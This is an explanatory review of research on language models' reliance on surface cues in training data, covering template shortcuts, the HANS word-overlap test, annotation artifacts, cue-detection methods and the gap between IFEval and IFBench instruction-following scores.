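Suppose a model has learned no association between templates and topics. For unrelated reasons, it answers each of 50 easy prompts correctly 90% of the time and each of 50 hard prompts correctly 30% of the time. After the first round, 45 easy and 15 hard prompts count as in-domain, while 5 easy and 35 hard ones count as cross-domain. With synonyms, the model should answer 45 of the 60 in-domain prompts correctly (75%), but only 15 of the 40 cross-domain ones (37.5%). This gap is about as large as OLMo-2-7B's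 on Sentiment140, even though this hypothetical model uses no template shortcut.

The groups may also have been very small. GPT-4o-mini's four in-domain scores on Sentiment140, one for each rewording, are 1.00, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.88, which all match fractions with a denominator of 8. Its cross-domain scores all match fractions with a denominator of 9. If the in-domain group had eight prompts and the cross-domain group had nine, the drop from 1.00 to 0.44 is the difference between eight correct answers out of eight and four out of nine.

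A grammatical cue does not explain OLMo-2-7B's results particularly well either. By the team's classification, a model that has tied a syntactic template to a topic should do well in-domain even with antonyms and random words. But on Sentiment140, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with synonyms, 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words, which looks more like an association with particular words. Llama 4 Maverick's scores on E-SNLI hardly changed across domains, which the team attributes to memorisation. But the model may have understood the task in different wordings, since it did better with synonyms and paraphrases than with antonyms.

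Shaib and colleagues describe their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results as speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Some changes in phrasing also made models refuse harmful requests less often, while others made them refuse more often. These results are consistent with template shortcuts in released models, but the evidence is much weaker than for the models the team trained itself.

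### Word overlap in natural language inference

Research on word overlap has a clearer test, because the meaning of each example determines the correct answer. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). For example, "The carpenter was praised by the engineer" entails "The engineer praised the carpenter." The two sentences share nearly all their words, so a model could get this example right by counting the shared words.

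*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test that detects three versions of this shortcut. In the broadest version, the model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise, so it would conclude from "The engineer praised the carpenter" that the carpenter praised the engineer. The second version applies only when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the third only when it is a complete grammatical unit within the premise. For example, "If the bridge closed, the mayor resigned" contains the clause "the bridge closed" but does not entail it.

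HANS has 10,000 examples for each of the three versions. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of them but not in the other half, which serves as a cue-conflict test. The researchers generated the sentences from templates and chose nouns and verbs that could combine freely, so a model could not pass by judging which hypotheses sounded plausible.

Four models trained on MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs written with the help of crowd workers, all did well on MultiNLI's own test. BERT, the strongest model of the time, scored 84%. On HANS, the models almost always answered correctly when entailment was the right answer. When it was not, most scores were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got every example wrong when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object.

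The sentences were not too difficult for people. Three linguists averaged 97%, and crowd workers scored 76% overall. The crowd workers were almost equally accurate whether or not the hypothesis followed, so they did not share the models' strong bias towards entailment.

MultiNLI's training data favored the shortcut. Complete word overlap went with entailment in 2,158 examples and with another label in only 261. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these 133 by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

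McCoy and colleagues largely removed the problem by adding 30,000 training examples built like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set. Most of the retrained models did very well on HANS, and BERT's score on MultiNLI's own test did not drop. Since the same networks could handle the HANS examples after different training, the original data was probably a large part of the cause.

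The fix did not always extend to new sentence types. The researchers left some types out of the added data and then tested BERT on them. It handled some well, including sentences that begin with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably". But its accuracy was zero when a passive premise entailed the hypothesis. The added data still included passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis, so BERT may have learned that passive premises never do.

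### Human and synthetic sentence pairs

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, asked whether a generator makes this shortcut worse. They expected synthetic data to be less diverse than human data and to contain a stronger link between word overlap and entailment, so that training on it would raise scores on MultiNLI and lower them on HANS.

Llama-2-7B was both the generator and the classifier. The generator was first trained on MultiNLI. It was then prompted with a label and wrote a premise and hypothesis to match. This produced 1,819,813 examples. A program discarded outputs from which it could not extract the two sentences, but the rest were not filtered for quality.

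The classifiers had first trained on one of six amounts of human data, from zero to 391,722 examples. Each then trained further on human data, a random sample of the synthetic data, or a deliberately biased sample. In the biased sample, the premise contained every word of the hypothesis in all of the entailment examples and in none of the others. Each kind of data came in three sizes, the largest with 73,080 examples split equally among the labels.

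Complete overlap occurred in 1.6% of the human entailment examples and 3.9% of the synthetic ones. It was also more common among synthetic examples with other labels, so it predicted entailment about as well in both datasets. Of the examples with complete overlap, 90% had the entailment label in the human data (2,139 of 2,380) and 92% in the synthetic data (24,360 of 26,554).

These rates imply roughly the following numbers in the largest training sets. Equal sampling of the three labels changes the synthetic percentage slightly.

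| Training set of 73,080 | Complete overlap, entailment | Complete overlap, other labels | Share labelled entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 399 | 45 | 90% |
| Synthetic, random sample | 939 | 89 | 91% |
| Synthetic, biased sample | 24,360 | 0 | 100% |

For classifiers with little earlier training, enough synthetic data improved MultiNLI scores about as much as human data did. Classifiers already trained on a lot of human data gained little from either. Only the classifier that had started with 20,000 human examples showed the expected combination of a higher MultiNLI score and a lower HANS score. HANS scores also fell noticeably for the classifier with the most earlier training, but not steadily as the amount of synthetic data grew.

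The classifiers did worst on almost every test when trained on the biased sample. Their accuracy on HANS examples where overlap pointed to the wrong answer fell towards zero as training continued. This control shows that the experiment could detect a stronger shortcut if the training data produced one.

However, synthetic data was slightly less effective than human data, which in most settings raised HANS scores more or lowered them less. The slightly stronger cue may explain this, but so may incorrect labels, since Zhang and Pavlick did not check whether each generated pair matched the label in its prompt. Correcting the labels while keeping the same amount of overlap would help separate the two explanations.

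Zhang and Pavlick's study, presented at a workshop on negative results, is useful but covers only one cue and one small generator. Their suggestion that unfiltered synthetic data would probably not cause significant problems goes further than this evidence, and they acknowledge that other biases may behave differently. The generator had also learned from MultiNLI before writing any examples, so it had human-written examples of how often overlap and entailment occur together. A generator working only from a prompt and a source text might not reproduce that balance.

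### How strong the correlation has to be

A cue's strength depends on both how often it predicts the right answer and how many examples contain it, because a model relies on a cue to the extent that doing so lowers the training loss. In the training sets of 73,080 examples, complete overlap occurs in 0.6% of the human examples and 1.4% of the randomly sampled synthetic ones. In the biased sample, it occurs in a third of the examples, and its absence is just as informative as its presence because every entailment example has it.

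Based on the counts, a model that uses only label frequencies to separate entailment from the other two labels has an average loss of 0.64 nats. Adding whether word overlap is complete can reduce this loss by about 0.004 nats in the human set and 0.011 in the random synthetic set, but it removes the entire loss in the biased set. The biased sample is therefore a much stronger test than the change from 90% to 100% might suggest.

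A rare cue can still do harm. The 2019 models failed on HANS after training on data in which complete overlap was just as rare. They may also have learned from partial overlap, which these counts do not include. Classifiers trained first on MultiNLI may have learned the shortcut there, and synthetic examples with almost the same correlation would do little to remove it.

The training set of Wikipedia facts resembles the biased sample more than the random one, because every example contained a template and the template always matched the kind of fact. Together, the two studies show that a perfect correlation throughout the data can make a model depend strongly on wording, and that a small increase in an existing, rare correlation may not consistently make things worse. Neither study tested the wide range in between. A developer whose dataset uses one sentence pattern for 95% of its medical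 questions and 20% of its legal ones cannot tell from these results whether that is safe. Zewe reports that Shaib and colleagues want to study whether more varied templates would help, but they have not tested this yet.

The effect sizes in the two studies are not comparable. Shaib and colleagues gave the same trained model different prompts, so their 51-point drop measures how much the answers depend on the template. Zhang and Pavlick gave the same test to classifiers trained on different data, which measures what synthetic data adds beyond human data. A model could depend heavily on a cue and still show no difference in Zhang and Pavlick's comparison if the human data contained the cue to the same degree.

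The tasks also differ. A HANS example has a correct answer that a reader can work out from the two sentences, whereas a vague prompt about Paris has several reasonable completions. The classifiers in the HANS study chose among three labels instead of writing answers, so the study tests synthetic training data but not instruction tuning in the usual sense. The closest equivalent for instruction tuning would be to train one model on document-grounded questions from people and another on questions from a generator, then test both on the same questions, in which word overlap points to the wrong sentence.

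## How reliance on surface cues is detected

The easiest way to look for surface cues is to count them in the data before training. Checks that need a trained model take more work, but they come closer to showing whether a cue affects the model's answers.

### Counting cues in the data

The developer compares how often a feature occurs in examples with one label, or about one topic, with how often it occurs in the whole dataset. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, did this for MultiNLI and for SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs based on photo captions. For both, crowd workers had read each premise and written one hypothesis that it entails, one that it contradicts and one that it leaves open. The study's term for the patterns they left behind is annotation artifacts. For every word and label, the researchers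 computed the pointwise mutual information:

> PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))]

The pointwise mutual information between a word and a label is zero when they occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they occur together more often. In an example from *HypoNLI* (2020), 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" are labeled as contradictions. If a third of all hypotheses have that label, the value is log(0.852 / 0.333), or about 0.94. Rare words can get high values by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating.

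SNLI workers who needed an entailed sentence often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For contradictions they favoured words such as "nobody" and "no", and for neutral sentences they added adjectives or purposes. Length also helped predict the label, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. The workers' guidelines may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors." Examples in a generator's prompt could influence its output in a similar way.

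Counting can show only that a cue is available to a model, not that the model uses it. It also misses features that nobody thought to count. Even the most predictive words in these datasets were not very frequent, so a developer may end up with a long list of weak cues.

### Training on part of the input

A partial-input test measures the combined effect of many cues without showing which ones the model uses. The developer removes something essential from every example, trains a model on the rest and checks whether it can still predict the answers. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test examples, compared with 34.3% for a baseline that always chooses the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% and the baseline 35.4%. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language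 Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models outperformed the same kind of baseline on six of ten datasets.

Model-written data can contain the same cues in a stronger form. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI and tested them on pairs from GPT-4. A BERT classifier scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's pairs, and a simple word-counting classifier scored 64% and 82%. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI. Test questions from a second generator may therefore contain the same cues as the first generator's data, so they are not a safe substitute for human-written questions.

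For document-grounded data, the developer could remove the questions and train a model to predict the answers from the passages alone. A high score would point to a cue such as the answer's position in the passage. This test would miss the word-matching shortcut, however, because measuring overlap requires both the question and the passage. Similarly, in SNLI, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of the entailment examples but only 0.2% of the others, and a classifier trained without the premise cannot use this cue.

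A good score on partial input does not always mean the data is faulty. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined models that answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Some of their strategies were shallow, such as picking the option that differed from the rest. In other cases, the model inferred the probable question and answered it, which takes real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) distinguishes these cases by prompting a model to give an answer and guess the missing question, then prompting a model to judge whether the guess matches the original or at least tests the same knowledge.

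A poor score can also mislead if the developer trains on complete examples and removes part of the input only at test time. The incomplete input is unlike anything in training, so a model may handle it oddly while still relying on the cue in complete examples. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) ran this kind of test on MultiNLI. Without the premise, BERT scored 35.5%, almost exactly the score from always choosing the most common label, while an older network scored 45.2%. The paper treats BERT's result as a sign that it does not exploit the artifacts, but the unfamiliar input could also explain the low score.

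### Finding what a dataset lacks

Neither method reveals content that is absent from a dataset. Recent work looks for such gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a language model's internal activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. In the version that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, describe, an encoder turns an activation vector x into feature strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds x from them:

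> z = ReLU(xW), x̂ = zWᵀ
>
> loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises active features, so training favours descriptions that use few of them.

To find the gaps in a dataset, Li and colleagues ran it through the model alongside a large reference collection for the same task. GPT-4o mini read the text that activated each feature most strongly and judged whether the feature was relevant. For detecting harmful requests, one relevant feature responded to questions about whom to rob. The team then calculated

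> coverage = relevant features active in the dataset / relevant features active in the reference collection

A generator wrote new examples for the missing features, and a program kept only those that activated them. In harmful-request detection, feature coverage correlated at 0.95 with the trained model's score, while ordinary measures of varied wording predicted the score poorly. Datasets with higher coverage may differ in other ways too, but scores still rose with coverage of the missing features when the team fixed the number of synthetic examples at 200. Li and colleagues caution that features from a single layer may not be enough for complex reasoning.

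*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) applied the idea to safety training for Qwen3-8B. Its synthetic examples covered 99.74% of the target features, far more than ordinary sampling with the same budget. The procedure discarded any example that failed to activate its target, so this coverage is less informative than the training results. The model handled 71.75% of harmful and harmless requests correctly after training on 8,000 real safety examples, and 78.75% after training on 120,000. A mixture of 4,000 real and 4,000 synthetic examples came close to the higher figure.

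The Qwen Team calls coverage a first-pass estimate because a feature counts as covered if just one example activates it. A dataset can cover every relevant feature and still have the answer in the most similar sentence 95% of the time. Coverage also depends on the reference collection, since content missing from both it and the dataset doesn't count as a gap.

Sparse autoencoders could also help find cues directly, though neither study used them for this. One of Li and colleagues' features responded only to the word "According", and their procedure excluded it as irrelevant to the task. Someone looking for surface cues would keep it and check whether it is associated with particular answers. The Qwen Team ranked features by how much more often they were active in toxic text than in clean text. The same comparison between topics or labels might reveal a stylistic cue that is hard to express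 as a list of words.

### Changing the cue or the meaning

To learn whether a trained model uses a cue, the developer has to change the input and see whether the answer changes. One kind of edit changes the cue but keeps the meaning, so the right answer stays the same. The reworded Orrin Bridge question about the "new metal roadway" is an example.

The other kind keeps the cue and changes the meaning. Suppose the question is still "Which engineer designed a replacement in steel?", but the end of the passage now reads:

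> After a flood destroyed it in 1891, the engineer Clara Voss refused to design a steel replacement. Her colleague Ida Brandt agreed to design one.

The sentence about Voss still shares the most words with the question, but the right answer is now Ida Brandt. If the model answers "Voss", it has probably matched words or remembered the original passage, and replacing Voss's name with an invented one would help to show which. The developer needs both edits that preserve the right answer and edits that change it, because a model that gives the same answer whatever the passage says would pass every test that preserves the answer. Shaib and colleagues' rewordings mostly preserve it, while HANS includes examples in which the premise shares words with the hypothesis but does not entail it.

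### Letting a model propose the cues

Edits by hand are slow, and the developer has to suspect a cue before testing it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both parts for text classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels. For MultiNLI, the procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads batches from a sample of 5,000 examples without their labels. It proposes surface patterns and writes each as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. This produced 625 candidate rules.
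2. A program runs the rules, a second model checks that each does what its description promises, and the first model rewrites faulty ones. After the removal of duplicates, 172 rules remained.
3. A statistical test checks whether each rule goes with a label in one part of the sample, with a correction for the large number of tests. The association must then hold in the other part. The program drops rules that are true of nearly everything or predict too little, and keeps the ten with the best combined scores.
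4. The trained classifier labels examples in which a cue is present but points to the wrong label. The cue passes if the classifier chooses that wrong label more often than it does on examples without the cue.
5. GPT-4o edits the examples to remove the cue while preserving the relation between the sentences. The Python rule confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the meaning. If the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label, the cue counts as used.

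Suppose the premise is "The mayor closed the bridge" and the hypothesis is "The mayor did not close the bridge." Changing the hypothesis to "The mayor left the bridge open" removes the negation but keeps the contradiction. If the classifier's probability for contradiction falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the change for this example is −15 percentage points.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, a related model with more thorough pretraining. All ten cues passed the fourth step. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and each cue had the same result in three training runs. The table lists five of the ten cues. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

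| Surface cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Mean change after removal, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none", in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
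| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

Negation is a cue in the hypothesis alone, and removing the whole premise had failed to reveal that BERT relies on this kind of cue. Adjusting training to counteract the confirmed cues raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its MultiNLI score by no more than 1.2 points.

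The cue with the highest odds ratio failed the last step for both models, but the test may have had too few examples. The cue occurs in only 1% of contradictions, or about 17 in a balanced sample of 5,000, and its average change of −7.4 points is larger than those of two cues confirmed for BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava take the result as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect a model, which is true in general, but this cue is a poor example.

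To leave a hypothesis with only two words shared with the premise, GPT-4o may have to rewrite most of it, which may make it less natural or less clearly entailed. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept their original label. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit cannot hold everything else fixed. When an example contained several cues, they removed them together, so the measured changes are upper limits on what each cue contributes. Edits of similar size that leave the cue in place would be a good control.

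A person still has to judge whether the features UNMASK finds are legitimate. In sentiment data, it found words such as "superb" and "worst", but removing them without changing the sentiment had no significant effect on BERT. In a dataset of online comments, removing insults such as "idiot" while keeping the label lowered the probability BERT gave that a comment was toxic by 66.8 points, and removing mentions of race or ethnicity lowered it by 46.3. Relying on a group's name is plainly a fault, but an insult is often part of what makes a comment toxic.

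Compound rules can find cues that word counts miss. On the comments, the ten words with the highest mutual information were all insults, while UNMASK's rules picked up six of the eight groups that the dataset's own labels cover. But some patterns of topic and style can't be written as a line of Python. UNMASK's closest trial to instruction tuning used preference data, which marks one answer to a prompt as better than another. Length, formatting and apologetic refusals helped predict which answer was marked as better, but the trial didn't test a trained model, so it doesn't show which cues a model would use.

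### Separating the effect of tuning

The model may have relied on the cue before tuning, or the conflicting questions may be harder for any model. The developer should therefore test the model on the same questions before and after tuning. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Cue and answer agree | Cue and answer conflict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| After tuning | 92% | 55% | 37 points |

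Someone who tested only the tuned model might blame tuning for the whole gap of 37 points. Six of those points were there already, so the part to attribute to tuning is

> (92 − 55) − (80 − 74) = 31 points

A same-distribution test would hide this. If the cue agrees with the answer in 95% of the held-out questions, overall accuracy rises from 79.7% to about 90%, and the tuning looks like a clear success. The 19-point loss on conflicting questions has little effect on overall accuracy because they make up only 5% of the test.

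The subtraction assumes that only the model changed between the two rounds. The prompt and scoring have to suit both versions, since a base model can lose points for failing to stop or using the wrong format. The result is also less precise with fewer questions. With 200 questions in each group, and treating the four scores as independent, the standard error of the 31-point result is about 6 points. With 50, it is about 12, and a smaller effect could easily be noise.

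The calculation also doesn't show what in the tuning data widened the gap. To find out, the developer can tune a second copy of the model on an equally large set of similar questions in which the cue no longer predicts the answer. If the gap grows by only 4 points in that copy, rather than 31, the cue probably accounts for most of the 27-point difference.

### When the test inherits the data's faults

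Same-source evaluation can also reward a model for repeating false statements. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) used Gemini 1.0 Pro to write 2,676 conversations between students and a study-abroad advisor. A program filled question templates with random countries, degrees and sources of funding. Automatic checks found no duplicates or formatting errors, but none checked whether the answers were true.

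Hosen tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on 2,274 of the conversations, then gave the original and tuned models 50 prompts from the rest. Hosen measured how similar their answers were to Gemini's, and also had a Claude model score the answers from 0 to 3 without being told which model had produced them.

| Measure | Original model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning to Gemini's answers (BERTScore F1) | 0.098 | 0.161 |
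| Similarity of wording to Gemini's answers (ROUGE-L) | 0.194 | 0.213 |
| Accuracy, as scored by the judge | 2.14 | 1.74 |
| Helpfulness, as scored by the judge | 2.14 | 1.82 |
| Prompts on which the judge preferred the answer | 46% | 18% |

Checks against official sources then revealed four prompts on which the tuned model made a confident factual error and the original did not. For example, the tuned model told international students in Australia that they could join Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months. They are not eligible and must have private cover. The original model declined to answer only twice and the tuned model once, so refusals do not explain the original's advantage.

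The training data contained the same kinds of error. One of Gemini's answers listed Medicare as available after 12 months, and others gave entry requirements for made-up degrees that the random templates had produced. In a sample of 40 training answers, the judge found clear factual errors in 11 and less certain ones in another 5. If a held-out answer contains such an error, a tuned model that repeats it gets a higher similarity score.

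These numbers come from one judge and a small sample. The four errors to none are not an error rate, because Hosen checked only 18 prompts, selected from those on which the judge's accuracy scores differed, and the original model had scored higher on 16 of them. The study is also more about wrong facts than shortcuts, though it does show why similarity to the generator is a poor measure of quality. Hosen proposes a sharper test that compares the two models on prompts whose closest training examples are correct. If the tuned model does worse there too, bad facts cannot be the whole explanation.

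Synthetic test questions can also be more specific and technical than the ones people write. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared the two for four collections and found that this was generally true in three of them. A model tuned and tested on such questions gets little training on the vague ones people often ask, and the test won't reveal any resulting weakness.

### Other explanations for a drop

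The questions in a shifted test may be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue. Gururangan and colleagues called a test example "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier classified it correctly and "hard" otherwise. The best of three inference models of the time scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on its hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but the hard examples could also include more ambiguous sentences or more difficult inferences. Scores from people, or from a model that never trained on SNLI, would help separate these two explanations.

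Removing the easy examples from a test can create new cues. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in entailed and neutral examples and becomes a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing cues across the labels instead.

A model may also fail because it lacks knowledge that the new questions require. It may not know a term in a medical passage, for example, or may never have learned to satisfy an unfamiliar kind of constraint. The developer can ask about the term separately or explain it in the prompt. If the model answers the original question correctly once the term is explained, missing knowledge was probably the problem. Comparing the model with its untuned version also helps. In Hosen's study, the original Mistral model correctly told students that they could not join Medicare, so the tuned model's error was not due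 to a gap in Mistral's earlier training.

When a program or another model edits the questions, there is a particular risk that the new wording will be clumsy or ambiguous, and the model being tested may fail even if it never used the cue. The developer can have people answer a sample of the edited questions to check that they are still clear. The developer can also write equally awkward versions of questions in which the cue and the answer agree. A model that fails on these as often as on the questions where cue and answer conflict is probably reacting to the awkwardness.

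Benchmark leakage instead inflates the familiar score. A model that has seen a benchmark's questions and answers in training can recall them, so its score falls on new versions even if it does not rely on the cue. Leakage before tuning raises the scores of both the original and the tuned model, so the subtraction partly removes its effect. Leakage through the synthetic data, a real possibility when the generator works from benchmark questions, affects only the tuned model, so the subtraction does not remove it. The safest comparison uses newly written questions both for cases where the cue agrees with the answer and for cases where it conflicts.

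## Instructions of a kind not seen in training

A user might ask for a description of the Orrin Bridge in at most 60 words, without the word "steel". The length limit and the forbidden word are verifiable constraints, meaning that a short program can check them in the text without analyzing its meaning. Other verifiable constraints include a fixed number of paragraphs and a particular kind of bullet point.

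Constraints that code can check make synthetic instructions easy to produce. A developer needs only a collection of ordinary requests and a list of constraint templates with gaps for numbers and words. A program picks a request, adds one or more constraints and fills in the gaps. The same checking code works for every instruction built from a given template. With 25 templates, there are 2,300 ways to choose three, although some of these combine constraints that contradict each other. A dataset of 100,000 instructions can therefore look varied while containing only 25 kinds of constraint. A model trained on it may learn 25 routines instead of the general skill of reading and following a constraint.

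### IFEval and IFBench

IFEval, the most popular test of this skill, dates from 2023 and has 25 constraint types. By 2025, many models scored above 80% on it, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Developers had also begun to build training data from the same list. The training data for Nemotron-4 340B, for example, included synthetic instructions combined with IFEval's constraint types. For a model trained this way, IFEval is close to a same-distribution test.

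In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types. They wrote some of the constraints and collected others from people who use language models. They added most of the constraints to unreleased requests from real chatbot users, and annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. One constraint requires two statements for every question, another requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and a third requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The team also wrote 29 other constraint types for training, called IFTrain.

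GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the institute that made IFBench, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

The best models have since closed much of the gap. *IFBench Benchmark*, a live results page from the independent testing organisation Artificial Analysis, lists Grok 4.3 at 83.3%, and Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. IFEval scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gap for these three models is at most about 17 points, compared with 53.5 for Tülu 3.

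Progress has been uneven, however. In May 2026, Ai2, which created IFBench, reported scores of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 75.9% for GPT-5.5, but only 54.3% to 58.6% for the leading Claude models, even though Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis' general ranking at the time. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of work on coding and tool use, where developers invest heavily.

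Higher IFBench scores may not mean better generalisation. The benchmark's constraints and checking code have been public since 2025, so developers could have trained on similar constraints, as they did with IFEval's. Only a new set of constraints could rule this out.

### Training on some constraints and testing on others

Pyatkin and colleagues trained models mainly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a program checked each answer, and training made the successful ones more likely. The prompts combined requests from an existing instruction dataset with constraints from IFEval and IFTrain.

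| Starting model | IFEval, before | IFEval, after | IFBench, before | IFBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, before its final training stage | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The gains on IFBench are large, but not all of its constraints were really new to these models. IFTrain and IFBench both include, in almost the same words, an instruction to place a given keyword at an exact position in a given sentence. IFTrain also has an instruction to include a palindrome, and IFBench has one to include at least ten. Some of the improvement may come from training on nearly the same constraints.

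The team then varied the training data, including the number of constraints in each prompt. Training with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Harder combinations may force a model to read every constraint, though they also give it more practice per prompt.

The range of numbers in the training instructions also affected scores. If a test sets a maximum of anywhere from 1 to 20 sentences, a developer can train on the same range, a wider one that includes it, or a separate one such as 20 to 40. Training on a separate range consistently gave the lowest IFEval scores. The wider range did about as well as the same range, and often better.

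IFEval scores fell most when the team removed all constraints on length or keywords from training, and barely changed when it removed those on letter case or certain formats. A model may already handle some constraints well enough without being trained on them, or learn them from related ones.

The choice of training method affected scores on familiar constraints more than on unfamiliar ones. When both methods started from the partly trained Tülu model and used the same prompts and checks, RLVR scored 10 points higher than direct preference optimization on the familiar constraints in IFEval (89.65 against 79.67), but only 1.3 points higher on the unfamiliar ones in IFBench (30.6 against 29.3).

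### Narrow learning or harder constraints

A model that had learned IFEval's particular constraints would score high on IFEval and low on IFBench. The two tests use the same task and scoring method and differ only in their constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models strongly overfit to IFEval's small set of constraints.

But a model with no such bias would also score lower if the new constraints were harder, and many of them are. The team deliberately included challenging ones. Before the extra training, the Tülu model scored 45.3% on IFBench's counting constraints and 35.2% on its formatting constraints, but only 7.0% on its word-choice constraints, which include using only words whose length is a prime number and alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables. Many people would struggle with these too. The study doesn't include human scores or a comparison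 with a model known not to have been trained on IFEval's constraints.

Tülu's gains during training also fit the difficulty explanation. Between the supervised fine-tuning stage and the finished model, its score rose by 9.6 points on IFEval and 8.2 on IFBench. If the later stages had mainly taught it IFEval's constraints, its IFEval score should have risen much more than its IFBench score.

The experiment with number ranges is better evidence of narrow learning because only the training changed. The test stayed the same, so its difficulty can't explain why one trained model did worse than another. A model that had fully learned to count sentences would do just as well with a limit of 10 after practising on limits of 20 to 40, although smaller numbers may need some practice of their own.

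Another result suggests that the models could satisfy many of the new constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues tested a version in which the model receives a finished answer and is then asked to rewrite it to satisfy the constraint. After RLVR on ordinary single requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7% on IFBench constraints in this form, compared with 45.9% when the request and the constraint came together. Part of its difficulty was evidently handling both at once. Rewriting may just be easier, though, so this doesn't show that training on IFEval's constraints caused the difficulty.

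The 2026 IFBench scores also suggest that differences in training matter a great deal, since they cluster by developer. Difficulty alone explains this pattern poorly, because if IFBench were only a harder version of IFEval, the strongest general models should lead it.

The gap therefore probably reflects both narrow learning and harder constraints, so its size is a poor measure of overfitting. A cleaner experiment would split one pool of constraints at random, train one model on each half, and test both on the whole pool. If each model did better on its own half, difficulty could not be the reason.

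### How many kinds of instruction

If narrow practice is the problem, training on more kinds of instruction should help more than adding examples of the same kinds. In 2024, Dylan Zhang and colleagues reported evidence for this from string-rewriting tasks, in which an instruction specifies which characters to replace and with what. They found that how well models followed new instructions depended more on the number of distinct instructions in training than on the number of examples. Such tasks allow tight control, but they are far simpler than requests in ordinary language.

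The results for constraints are less clear. Pyatkin and colleagues trained on all 29 IFTrain types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's, for a total of 34 to 54. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, as expected, since IFEval tests those same types. IFBench scores depended much less on the number added. The team still concludes that a larger and more varied set helps generalisation, but this experiment supports that only modestly. Perhaps 34 types already provide most of the benefit, or the added types had little in common with IFBench's.

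Language models can also generate varied instructions. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech prepared a model for more than 200 internal applications. Its developers wrote 54 constraints by hand, then used language models to expand them into 43,000, with programs to check them. After further automatic filtering, RLVR on this material raised the model's score on a Russian version of IFEval from 0.787 to 0.827. The report doesn't compare the 43,000 constraints with a smaller set, so it's unclear whether the expansion helped. Thousands of variations on 54 ideas may also add less variety than their number suggests.

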